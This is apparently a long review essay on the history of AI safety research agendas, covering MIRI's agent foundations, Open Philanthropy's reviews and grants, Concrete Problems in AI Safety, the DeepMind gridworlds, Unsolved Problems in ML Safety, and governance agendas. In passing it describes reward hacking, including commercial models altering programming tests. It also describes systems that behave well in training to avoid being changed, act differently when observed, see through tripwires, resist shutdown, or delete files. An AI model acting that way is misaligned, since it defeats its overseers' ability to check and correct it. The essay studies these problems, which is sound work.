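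A focused topic helps people build aligned systems in particular, and does less to speed up AI in general. The agenda had some difficulty meeting this standard, because a better theory of reasoning could help anyone who wants to build a better reasoner. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged this, but argued that the theory would help careful developers far more than careless ones, because developers could probably reach superintelligence with poorly understood shortcuts but could not align it that way. The leading systems later came from training large neural networks, and there is little sign that agent foundations sped them up. This is only mildly reassuring, since research that doesn't affect how people build AI can't do much for safety either.

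The argument about delegation is the most original, and it works best for error tolerance. An AI that has reason to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to design the mechanism by which they correct it. By contrast, almost any capable AI would benefit from better computer vision, so it would have no reason to sabotage that work. For decision theory and logical uncertainty, Soares and Fallenstein made the subtler point that people cannot safely delegate a task they don't know how to state. One could ask an AI for better approximations to Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical method for updating beliefs on evidence, but it would be far riskier to ask for "good ways" to update beliefs before anyone had understood probability.

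This argument seems right about choosing definitions but much less convincing about proving theorems. Once researchers have stated a problem exactly, a person or a simple program can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, so mathematics is among the safest things to delegate. MIRI's published papers contained plenty of definitions and proofs, and the criterion clearly justifies having humans do the work only for the definitions.

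### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016, Open Philanthropy tested the agenda in a way unusual for a funder. It asked MIRI for noteworthy recent results, and MIRI sent five. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided the internal reviews of four of these among themselves, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey, by then a programme officer there, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Decision-makers and advisers then met for a day.

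| Result | Reviewers | Main judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection in a proof-checking program | Two advisers, one outsider | Technically impressive |
| Optimal predictors (unfinished draft) | Two advisers, two outsiders | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence | Two advisers, two outsiders | Sound, but of doubtful use |
| Online learning with unbounded delays | Two advisers, two outsiders | Adds little, with gaps in the proofs |
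| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Dewey and Christiano only | No published review |

The reviews in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) differ widely on how hard the work was. The outside reviewer of the reflection paper, which describes a chain of programs of any chosen length in which each checks its successor, thought that perhaps 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. One reviewer of the online learning paper thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof.

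"Inductive Coherence" drew more fundamental objections. The paper describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that becomes increasingly reasonable as computing time grows without limit. One outsider saw no reason to think the paper's requirements were the right ones, and noted that the algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially. An adviser argued that a program could safely overlook some patterns if it estimated its uncertainty accurately, and that one meeting the paper's standard could still be confidently wrong when it had to act. The adviser expected that studying a real system, such as the Go program AlphaGo, would easily yield stronger results.

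Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

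These verdicts cover only part of the agenda. Four of the results concerned logical uncertainty and one concerned reflection, so nobody reviewed work on error tolerance or value learning. Open Philanthropy had also asked for a selection that favoured work by newer staff, partly to avoid older papers that Christiano might have collaborated on.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early, to keep an unusual approach alive, and to allow for the possibility that its own assessment was wrong. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as support for studying the questions in its research agendas, but Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about the main agenda when it gave the money.

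### MIRI's replies

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with many of the criticisms. He did not expect advanced AI to work by proving theorems, and said MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for stating claims about what programs do. He was not looking for practical algorithms either. Existing ideal theories of induction cannot be computed at all, so he regarded an algorithm that finishes in double-exponential time as progress. He welcomed the more applied research that one adviser preferred, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI.

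Soares had also predicted the reviews. He gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would find the inductive coherence paper "meh", and 20% each to good and bad. For its importance in reducing AI risk, he thought the advisers' most likely verdict was "bad", at 45%. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had expected lukewarm reviews whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, the reviews were poor evidence against MIRI, and donors had hardly any way to find out whether the research was going well.

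Soares traced the dispute to two disagreements. He thought it was much harder to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research could more easily change what kind of transformative AI came first, perhaps as much as the field had changed when it moved from hand-written expert systems to deep learning. His case for MIRI's research needed both claims, because agent foundations would explain the danger but not remove it if nobody could steer the field towards systems that fit the theory.

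### Dewey's 2017 assessment

In 2017, Dewey published his own view, limited to highly reliable agent design. He had often struggled to get a clear argument from his conversations with MIRI, so he reconstructed one. In his reconstruction, some advanced systems will become so powerful that people can no longer intervene. Without a satisfying account of how a system should reason, designers will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so designers should first understand reasoning deeply. Dewey thought this argument supported basic science in general and did not depend on showing that decision theory, for example, would prevent a particular accident.

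Soares broadly accepted the summary but changed the step about minor mistakes. He meant early design choices that look small but make everything afterwards harder, like the 1970s decision to mark the end of text in the C programming language with a special character, which still causes security holes. He also thought a careful project would most likely fail by getting stuck, either because it couldn't build a general AI at all or because it found that its system was misaligned and didn't know how to fix it in a reasonable time.

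Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that builders should worry if they could not explain why a system was safe, but he doubted that this kind of theory would provide the explanation. He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict or fix its faults, and he thought early advanced AI would probably resemble the machine learning of the day. Most AI researchers had not become advocates of the work, including some he considered thoughtful about the risks. He therefore gave a roughly 20% chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned systems if it matured while little other alignment work took place. Allowing for other research, he lowered this to about 10%.

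The research he preferred drew heavily on Christiano's writing. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people when unsure. The system would not need a perfect model of human values, because it could infer from even a rough one that people don't want it to kill them. One commenter replied that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it.

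Dewey's appeal to expert opinion was the weakest part of his case, as he partly recognised. He believed MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. His point about precedent was stronger, because MIRI could have answered it by using its theory to diagnose a fault in a working system. Soares replied with an analogy to probability theory, which is useful in machine learning. The analogy suggests that this kind of theory can matter, but it does not show that MIRI's own theory had been useful in this way.

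*Plausible cases for HRAD work*, a forum post about highly reliable agent design (HRAD), separates two hopes that people often conflate in such exchanges. Researchers might use the work to become less confused about intelligence, or they might want a theory precise enough to build from. Dewey's doubts about applying axioms to neural networks are a strong objection to the second hope but a weaker one to the first, since studying the cauldron robot might help someone think more clearly about off switches, however the robot is built.

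### Larger grants

Dewey had thought MIRI was about the right size for this research and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow, but its funding still grew a great deal. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), the next grant was $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Logical induction meets two requirements that simple methods could not meet together. A reasoner's probabilities should respect logic, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. They should also respect observed patterns, so that the reasoner treats 3 and 5 as equally likely for a distant digit of π.

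Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance, but the funder now had better evidence that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Because it had made more grants in the field, it also worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists a further grant of $2.65 million over two years. The 2020 grant was $7.7 million, also over two years. MIRI (2020) said that this and the rest of the previous grant would cover roughly 60% of its predicted budget for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy wrote that it still saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The fifteenfold increase therefore does not show that the funder's belief in agent foundations had grown.

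### The second agenda

MIRI had meanwhile tried a different starting point. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) supposed that future AI might resemble the learning systems of the day and asked how to design such systems to serve their operators' interests. They concentrated on two problems, choosing the right objective and avoiding harm when the objective is slightly wrong.

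Their eight research areas were:

- inductive ambiguity identification, in which a system notices cases that its training data leave undecided
- robust human imitation
- informed oversight, which helps a less capable overseer judge what a system has done
- generalisable environmental goals, which concern the world and not just the system's sensors
- conservative concepts, which keep a system close to the examples people have approved
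- impact measures, which discourage large side effects
- mild optimisation, which means doing a task without pushing it to extremes
- averting instrumental incentives, such as the incentive to resist shutdown.

The first three of the eight areas concern what MIRI's *New paper* (2016) calls act-based agents, which act on their users' short-term preferences and pursue no long-term goal of their own. Several of the areas develop value learning and error tolerance, the two challenges that had received one topic each in 2014. For example, ambiguity identification had appeared under value learning, and low impact under error tolerance. Decision theory and logical uncertainty are not among the headings.

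Open Philanthropy thought it might rate this agenda more highly, but in 2016 there was too little work on it to review. It also wondered whether MIRI was the right place for it, since Jessica Taylor, a recent hire, was the only staff member with much hands-on machine learning experience. MIRI did not take the agenda far. It appeared in 2020, with the same eight areas, as a chapter in a book on the ethics of AI. Agent foundations lasted longer, and Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant restated many of its problems in 2019 under the name "embedded agency".

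### The argument since deep learning

One of the two claims on which Soares's case rested has not held up. Deep learning came first, and basic research did not change that. If Lifland and colleagues' 2026 forecasts are even roughly right, transformative AI will arrive well within the 20 years that Open Philanthropy's advisers had in mind, which is the scenario in which they were most confident that agent foundations would not help.

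His other claim, that alignment is very hard without a principled understanding, has held up better. Dewey halved his already low credence in agent foundations because other research, above all Christiano's alternative, looked more promising. But Christiano now wants a pause until alignment is much better. His position suggests that MIRI was right not to assume that learning from people would be enough, though it isn't evidence that logical induction or a better decision theory would have worked. Yudkowsky and Soares still think alignment is very hard without a principled understanding, but they have given up MIRI's original plan. By 2025 they were arguing for a halt to AI development because nobody understands these systems well enough.

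The warning about delegation has also become more practical. If AI systems surpass the best human research teams in 2027, developers will be tempted to assign them the alignment problem, including the design of mechanisms for people to correct AI. Soares and Fallenstein gave this design work as their main example of what humans should finish first, and the suspend-button problem that Yudkowsky described was still unsolved when they wrote.

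## How did machine-learning researchers redefine the problem areas?

Few machine-learning researchers took up MIRI's agenda. They build systems that learn from data, and most of MIRI's topics included nothing they could build or measure. Between 2015 and 2021, several groups wrote new lists of problems that their colleagues could start on with existing tools.

### One list for cars and superintelligence

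*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) covered both self-driving cars and superintelligence in a few pages. The article first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015. Stuart Russell is co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark is a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute. Dewey published his own three-way split the same year. Attendees of a 2015 conference on the future of AI contributed to the draft, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on it.

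The short-term half covers economics, law and ethics, and computer science. Economists might study which jobs machines will take over first, and lawyers might study who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. The computer science has four areas, one for each way a system can fail to do what people want:

- Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Engineers had managed this for an operating-system kernel, but a robot is harder because its designers know only part of the environment it will work in.
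- Validity means ensuring that a system which meets its formal requirements does nothing unwanted. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible may empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again.
- Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system, for instance through flaws like Heartbleed, a hole that researchers found in widely used encryption software in 2014.
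- Control means letting people step in once the system is running. The main test case was the handover between a self-driving car and its driver.

A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement, as with the vacuum cleaner. Another proof won't fix a wrong ψ, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

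The long-term half applies the same four headings to systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Verification now includes systems that rewrite themselves, and validity includes several of MIRI's topics, such as decision theory. Security includes containers for systems that may attack them from the inside. Control includes research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist being switched off or altered.

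The article makes two arguments that connect short-term and long-term research. The first is that some work serves both, since software without low-level bugs is useful in a car and in a superintelligence. The second is that long-term research is like home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house probably won't burn down. Russell and colleagues thought few people could be confident that the chance of superintelligence was negligible, given the record of such predictions. For example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance argument justifies a modest budget, as Russell and colleagues acknowledged, but it doesn't show how to spend it.

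There was probably also a diplomatic reason. Some people had called the agenda "anti-AI", which Russell and colleagues vigorously denied. AI researchers who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still sign a letter that covered problems like making cars reliable, so the 8,000 signatures are poor evidence of how many people wanted research on superintelligence.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, the longer companion document, says much more about superintelligence under the same headings. Security includes software, hardware and psychological containment, tripwires, and ways to detect an intent to deceive. Validity includes goal stability, or whether a system will keep its goals as it changes. The survey also warns that formal verification might be too expensive for whichever team is closest to building superintelligence. In that case, it suggests finding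 out which ordinary software bugs are most dangerous, such as those that lie dormant during testing or disappear when a programmer looks for them. The survey was partly a guide for applicants to the Future of Life Institute's grants programme, and it encouraged them to propose topics it had missed.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues dropped the long-term half of the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They thought people could discuss AI accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could lead to needless and imprecise speculation. They wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today", but expected the same problems to become more serious as AI systems learned more by trial and error, worked in more complicated surroundings and acted with less supervision. Four of the six authors were the technical advisers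 who reviewed MIRI's results for Open Philanthropy in 2016.

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The designer may have written down the wrong objective. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase that is in the way, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. This is called a negative side effect. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but there are too many things like vases to list them all. A general penalty for changing the room is hard to define. If the penalty depends on how far the room is from its original state, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing the room. If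 it depends on what would have happened had the robot done nothing, the designer has to decide what "nothing" means for a robot carrying a heavy box.

Penalising influence doesn't quite work either. One standard measure of influence is how much information the robot's choice of action can send into its future surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts for at most one bit, because the robot can only press it or not press it.

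A wrong objective may also contain a loophole, and exploiting one is called reward hacking. If the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, it can close its eyes. Clean offices usually use more bleach, so designers might base the robot's reward on how much bleach it uses, but then it can pour bleach down the drain. Soares and Fallenstein had cited the evolved circuit that became a radio as part of their case for theory. Amodei and colleagues cited it as one example of a general fault that researchers should reproduce in experiments and try to prevent. The circuit is good evidence that optimisation produces tricks nobody planned for, but it doesn't show whether theory or experiment is the better way to stop them.

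In other cases, the designer can recognise good work but doesn't have time to check it often. A person could find out whether the robot had thrown away anything valuable by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that after every training run. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour from a few careful checks and many quick ones. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with a simple task, such as balancing a pole, and revealing the reward to the learning system on only 10% of its attempts. The experimenter would then test whether it learned nearly as fast as a system given the reward every time.

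Learning can also go wrong when the objective is right. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a system experiment without causing serious harm. A cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but they probably can't list every danger for a system that runs a power grid. A second problem, distributional shift, occurs when conditions in use differ from those in training. A robot that learned to clean in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap.

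One way to handle distributional shift is to reweight the training data. If an input x has probability p₀(x) in training and p\*(x) in use, each training example gets the weight p\*(x)/p₀(x). Suppose people with a certain accent make up 10% of the recordings used to train a speech system but 40% of its users. Each of their recordings then gets a weight of 4, and every other recording gets a weight of 2/3. The method assumes that the same sounds stand for the same words in both settings, which researchers can check only with transcribed recordings from the new setting. It also can't correct for an accent that never occurs in the training data, because there are no examples to reweight.

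Sorting problems by the point of failure shows where each one comes from more clearly than MIRI's six topics did, but it doesn't make the list complete. For example, a system might learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded, and behave well in training because it expects to be changed if it doesn't. This is a failure of learning, since the designers chose the right objective, but neither safe exploration nor distributional shift describes the danger well.

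The main advantage of these problems over MIRI's was that outsiders could see whether anyone was making progress, for example by checking whether a robot still broke the vase.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind soon built tests for such problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small games in which an agent moves around a grid. The agent can see its reward, but the researchers also keep a performance score that it can't see. In a game about side effects, for instance, the agent can reach its goal and collect the full reward but lose points on the hidden score for pushing a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out.

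If the reward and the hidden score differ, the agent faces a specification problem, because it has the wrong objective. If they are the same and the agent still fails, it faces a robustness problem. Leike and colleagues tried two modern learning algorithms, and neither solved the games satisfactorily.

The games reintroduced simple versions of two superintelligence topics, interruption by people and self-modification. In the self-modification game, the agent can drink whisky, which makes its later moves more random. An agent that learns to avoid the whisky passes a clear test, but its success is very weak evidence that a superintelligence would keep its goals while redesigning itself.

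In 2018, Pedro Ortega and other DeepMind researchers added a third category, assurance. *Safe Machine Learning*, the page for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, describes specification as defining the system's purpose, robustness as designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling what it does, before and during use. The workshop's organisers put reward hacking, side effects and fairness under specification, and safe exploration and verification under robustness. Assurance included interpretability, monitoring, privacy and the ability to interrupt a system.

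Assurance is what people do to find and respond to faults in a system's specification or robustness, so it is a different kind of category from those two. Adding it was sensible, because designers can't fix a fault they haven't noticed. The addition also gave interpretability a prominence it had lacked among the five problems of 2016.

Another DeepMind paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), drew on earlier lists, including MIRI's, and reduced them to the question of how to create agents that do what their users intend. It proposed training one system to predict what the user would approve of, then training an agent to score well on those predictions. This combines specification with oversight, since the first system evaluates the agent in place of a person who can't check everything.

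### The 2021 revision

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the 2016 list into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both this paper and the 2016 one.

Hendrycks and colleagues explained the division by comparing AI risk to the risk from a wet floor, which depends on how hazardous the floor is, how many people walk on it and how badly a fall would hurt them. Robustness is like the lower fragility of young adults compared with old people. Monitoring reduces exposure to hazards, as warning signs keep people off the floor. Systemic safety improves the surroundings in which AI operates, as a fan dries the floor. Alignment makes the AI itself less hazardous, like a floor that isn't slippery in the first place.

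Robustness now covered attackers as well as rare events. A self-driving car has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or partly hidden, but ignore one printed on a shirt. Monitoring included searching for backdoors, which someone could create by tampering with a system's training. A face-recognition system with a backdoor might open the door to anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery. Monitoring also included abilities that surprise a system's developers. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had learned some arithmetic as it grew larger, although nobody had set out to teach it any. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that advanced systems might learn to behave differently when observed, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

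Systemic safety, the least familiar heading, covered using machine learning to repair insecure software and to help leaders forecast events, because even a reliable AI system is dangerous if attackers can take it over or a government uses it rashly in a crisis.

Hendrycks and colleagues also rated twelve problems from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Resistance to deliberate attacks scored lowest for neglectedness because it was already one of the most popular topics at leading conferences. Machine learning for cybersecurity scored three for neglectedness and tractability and two for importance. Newcomers could use these ratings to choose a topic, but Hendrycks and colleagues warned that if everyone did so, the neglected problems would suddenly become crowded.

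### Should safety research avoid making AI more capable?

The 2021 agenda is associated with a rule that safety research should add as little as possible to AI's general capabilities. The paper itself has only a milder version, which is to concentrate on cases where more capable systems are likely to be less safe, or where the problem is about to get harder for some other reason. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts from 2022, states the rule explicitly as one of its three pillars. The reasoning is that safety research needs many more people, but a larger field could bring the danger closer if its work also makes AI more powerful.

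In one of these posts, Hendrycks and a co-author applied the rule to each problem. They recommended research on honesty (a model stating only what it believes) rather than on truthfulness in general, because a model can also become more truthful by knowing more, which is an ordinary gain in capability.

The rule is a reasonable guide to where one more researcher can add most, because AI companies already have strong reasons to make models more knowledgeable. It is much less convincing as a prohibition, because safety and usefulness often go together. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with human feedback, a method that safety researchers had helped to develop and that is closely related to reward modelling. It made the models much better at doing what users ask and far more attractive as products. Researchers should have avoided this method only if the harm from faster progress was greater than the benefit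 of a workable way to train models on people's judgements. The harm may have been greater, but the rule alone doesn't establish that.

*Safetywashing* (2024) examined a related worry, that companies could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. It compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores were strongly correlated with capability, so a higher score on one of those benchmarks may show only that the model is more capable overall. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because a meaningless test could also have a low correlation.

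### What dropped out

By choosing problems they could test, researchers lost the questions that concerned systems nobody had built yet. Five topics from *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* fared as follows:

| Topic in 2015 | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that accept shutdown and correction | A remark under side effects | A sentence on detecting self-preservation and power-seeking |
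| Containing an untrusted system | Isolating an agent from its reward signal | Secure computers, mainly against outside attackers |
| Detecting intent to deceive | A warning that capable agents may see through tripwires | Part of monitoring |
| Verifying systems that rewrite themselves | Absent | Absent |
| Forecasting how fast AI will take off | Absent | Absent, though AI should help forecast other events |

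Nobody had solved these problems or shown that they were unimportant. Amodei and colleagues noted that MIRI had studied the safety of very advanced AI "at a more philosophical level", and said their own focus was modern machine learning. Researchers returned to deception once language models made it easier to study.

The 2021 paper also omitted some material to suit its readers. Hendrycks and his co-author wrote in their 2022 post that the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post was for people already worried about that risk, and its first problem is how to make AI systems averse to gaining power. They gave this problem top marks for importance and neglectedness, and wrote that only a handful of people were working on it. A student who had read only the paper might reasonably have thought it was a minor topic.

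### What became of the categories

Scalable oversight and reward hacking have lasted best. Scalable oversight is still a research area under that name, and training on human feedback became a standard step in making chatbots. Reward hacking has moved from toy games to commercial models, which sometimes pass a programming test by altering the test or writing code that works only for the cases the test checks.

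Negative side effects and safe exploration became less prominent as separate topics, probably because the leading systems of the early 2020s learned mainly from text, not by acting in an environment they could damage. They matter again now that companies let AI agents run commands, send emails and spend money. An agent that deletes files to free up space has the same fault as the cleaning robot that breaks a vase while cleaning.

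Researchers now usually treat distributional shift as part of robustness, where much of the work has aimed to stop users from tricking language models into giving harmful answers. The topics grouped under security in 2015 have since been split up. AI control now covers some of the questions about containment, while the use of AI for hacking has become a separate major concern. Hendrycks and colleagues called the hacking risk "speculative" in 2021 and rated its importance as only middling.

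Verification has changed more in form than in difficulty. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes approaches with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can audit. The first two parts correspond to φ and ψ in the 2015 article and have the same weakness, because a sound proof doesn't establish safety if the model of the world is inaccurate. The alternative is to rely on testing. Bloomfield and Rushby, who approached the question from the engineering of safety-critical computers, concluded in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that testing alone is not enough.

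Assurance and monitoring have probably grown the most. They correspond roughly to today's work on evaluations, interpretability and the monitoring of AI systems in use. The 2021 headings also spread beyond the technical literature. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses all four in its account of safety and security, although it also treats alignment as a separate hard problem.

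### Accidents that were not only technical

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems from 2016 with real AI failures. The short workshop paper seems to date from around 2020, since it cites nothing later. They argued that the categories describe some of what happens when AI fails but leave out much of the cause.

The researchers chose two fatal crashes as examples for safe exploration. In both, people failed to use a safety mechanism that worked. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the test driver was looking at a phone. Uber had a way for managers to review what drivers were doing, but according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, they rarely used it. The board blamed an "inadequate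 safety culture". In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over, but he had come to rely too much on the system and did nothing.

For side effects, Raji and Dobbe used a different kind of case, in which a company gained from something that harmed other people. Netflix had released customers' viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations, and some customers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe concluded that researchers should not assume the designer is benevolent.

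Raji and Dobbe illustrated the problem of scalable oversight with a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patients' records from the developers, so the developers relied on guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug changed how doctors should treat lung cancer, Watson's advice did not change, because only four patients in the drug's trial results had the disease. Raji and Dobbe suggested that some tasks are poorly suited to machine learning.

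Amodei and colleagues have a good reply to Raji and Dobbe. The two crashes, which involved a pedestrian in an unexpected place and a truck the colour of the sky, look like cases of distributional shift, one of the two problems that Raji and Dobbe did not examine. A car that noticed it was unsure and slowed down might have saved a life even with a distracted driver. The Netflix case falls outside the 2016 definition of an accident, and Amodei and colleagues had said they strongly supported separate work on privacy, fairness and policy. A person who can't reliably supervise a car has little hope of supervising a superintelligence, so the technical problems become more important as AI systems become more capable.

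This reply defends the five problems as research topics, but it doesn't show that solving them would make AI safe in practice. Uber's managers ignored a monitoring system they already had, and a company like that could ignore a better one. Four hand-picked cases can't show how often organisations are to blame, but they do show that a company can have a technical safeguard and still cause a preventable death.

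Later authors accepted some of this criticism. Hendrycks and colleagues cited Boeing, whose unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX, made to keep up with competitors, led to two crashes that killed 346 people. *Pragmatic AI Safety* made a "sociotechnical systems view" another of its three pillars. But the systemic safety research that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed was still machine learning, because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used specification, robustness and assurance to explain AI safety in a policy brief, and left out how to train operators and fit AI into existing networks. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) renewed the criticism and directed it at the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of the evidence.

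## Should research on society and government be part of the agenda?

Uber's managers had a way to check on their test drivers but rarely used it. If failures like that can undo good technical work, a research agenda that covers only the technology leaves out part of the problem. Dewey gave strategy its own area in 2015, but most of the technical lists that followed left research on institutions to others. Since then, some researchers have argued for a separate governance agenda, and others for technical research that deals with many people and many AI systems at once. Some want to merge safety and ethics into one field, and some think slowing AI down matters more than any technical research.

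### A separate agenda for governance

Dafoe (2018) argued in *AI Governance* for treating governance as a separate field. He described its problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions so that people develop and use advanced AI well. Safety researchers study how to build AI, while governance researchers study whether the people who build and use it will have the right goals and incentives, and enough time, training and support.

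Dafoe asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, it could probably reach superhuman ability in areas like hacking, persuasion or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. Nobody knows which abilities will arrive first, how hard it will be to make them safe, or what governments should do. Dafoe wanted researchers to have advice ready for that moment, and he divided their work into three clusters, which he compared to the work of building a new city:

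- The technical landscape covers what AI could do, when, and how suddenly. In the city, this is the price and strength of steel.
- AI politics covers what companies, governments and the public want and how they might harm one another. Its topics include surveillance, unemployment, trade and arms races. In the city, developers, residents and businesses have competing interests.
- AI ideal governance covers what people would build together if they could cooperate, including which values to serve and which institutions would serve them. In the city, this is the master plan.

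The technical landscape is close to Dewey's foresight, while politics and ideal governance split his strategy area. The agenda includes AI safety as a topic within the technical landscape, but the questions are ones a diplomat might ask, such as whether outsiders could tell if a system is safe. If they couldn't, governments would struggle to enforce a treaty that allowed only safe systems.

Dafoe included technical questions in a governance agenda partly because the pace of progress determines how long institutions have to react. He gave a model in which progress equals min(X, Y, Z), the scarcest of three inputs. If Y and Z are both 1 but X is 0, progress is 0, and it jumps to 1 when X rises to 1. A government that monitored only finished systems would get no warning of such a jump.

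Following a suggestion from Dewey, Dafoe listed four sources of catastrophe: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman AI that isn't aligned with human values, and competition that forces everyone to sacrifice what they care about to keep up. Technical agendas had mostly dealt with misaligned AI. Dafoe thought all four dangers arise because the people who take the risks don't bear most of the harm. A company that gambles with everyone's safety, for example, keeps the profit but suffers only a small share of the loss. He therefore considered the right institutions "close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks.

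Dafoe's best argument applies even to someone who cares only about losing control of AI. In his 2017 talk, he discussed a conjecture that alignment might be fairly easy if developers have enough time to test a finished system, as drug companies test a new medicine, but almost impossible otherwise. If that is right, the outcome depends on whether developers are racing each other, which better machine-learning research can't settle.

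The claim that good institutions are nearly sufficient is harder to defend. Institutions can give researchers time, but unless they ban superintelligence forever, somebody still has to find out how to build it safely. A drug company whose medicine fails a trial can abandon it and try another, but a developer whose AI fails a test may have no idea what to try next.

The breadth of Dafoe's agenda is also a weakness, because it makes it hard to know where to start. He admitted that it could feel like a "firehose" of questions, and he deliberately didn't rank them because he thought people should specialise according to their skills and interests. His simplest advice was to begin with the questions that appealed to them most. That was sensible in 2018, when almost any competent work was new, but it is less helpful if superintelligence may be only a year or two away and some questions need answers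 before others.

Research on society can also be added to a technical agenda instead of having a separate one. In 2026, the Singapore Consensus added a heading for societal resilience to its mainly technical list.

### Many people and many systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, kept their agenda technical but widened what counts as a technical problem. They examined 29 research directions and asked how each could help prevent human extinction. Their main concern was "prepotent" AI, meaning roughly AI that would change the world at least as much as humanity has and that people couldn't stop. They argued that AI might become prepotent without being superintelligent, or even as generally capable as a person.

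Critch and Krueger treated the use of AI as people delegating tasks to AI systems, and sorted their research directions by how many people and how many systems are involved.

| People and AI systems | Directions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one system | 12 | Learning a person's preferences |
| One person, many systems | 8 | Learning under several layers of supervision |
| Many people, one system | 5 | Sharing control over whether a system runs |
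| Many people, many systems | 4 | Finding stable outcomes among AI systems that people can live with |

They also divided the work in each row into comprehension, instruction and control. People need to understand what a system does, tell it what they want, and keep the ability to stop it or take over.

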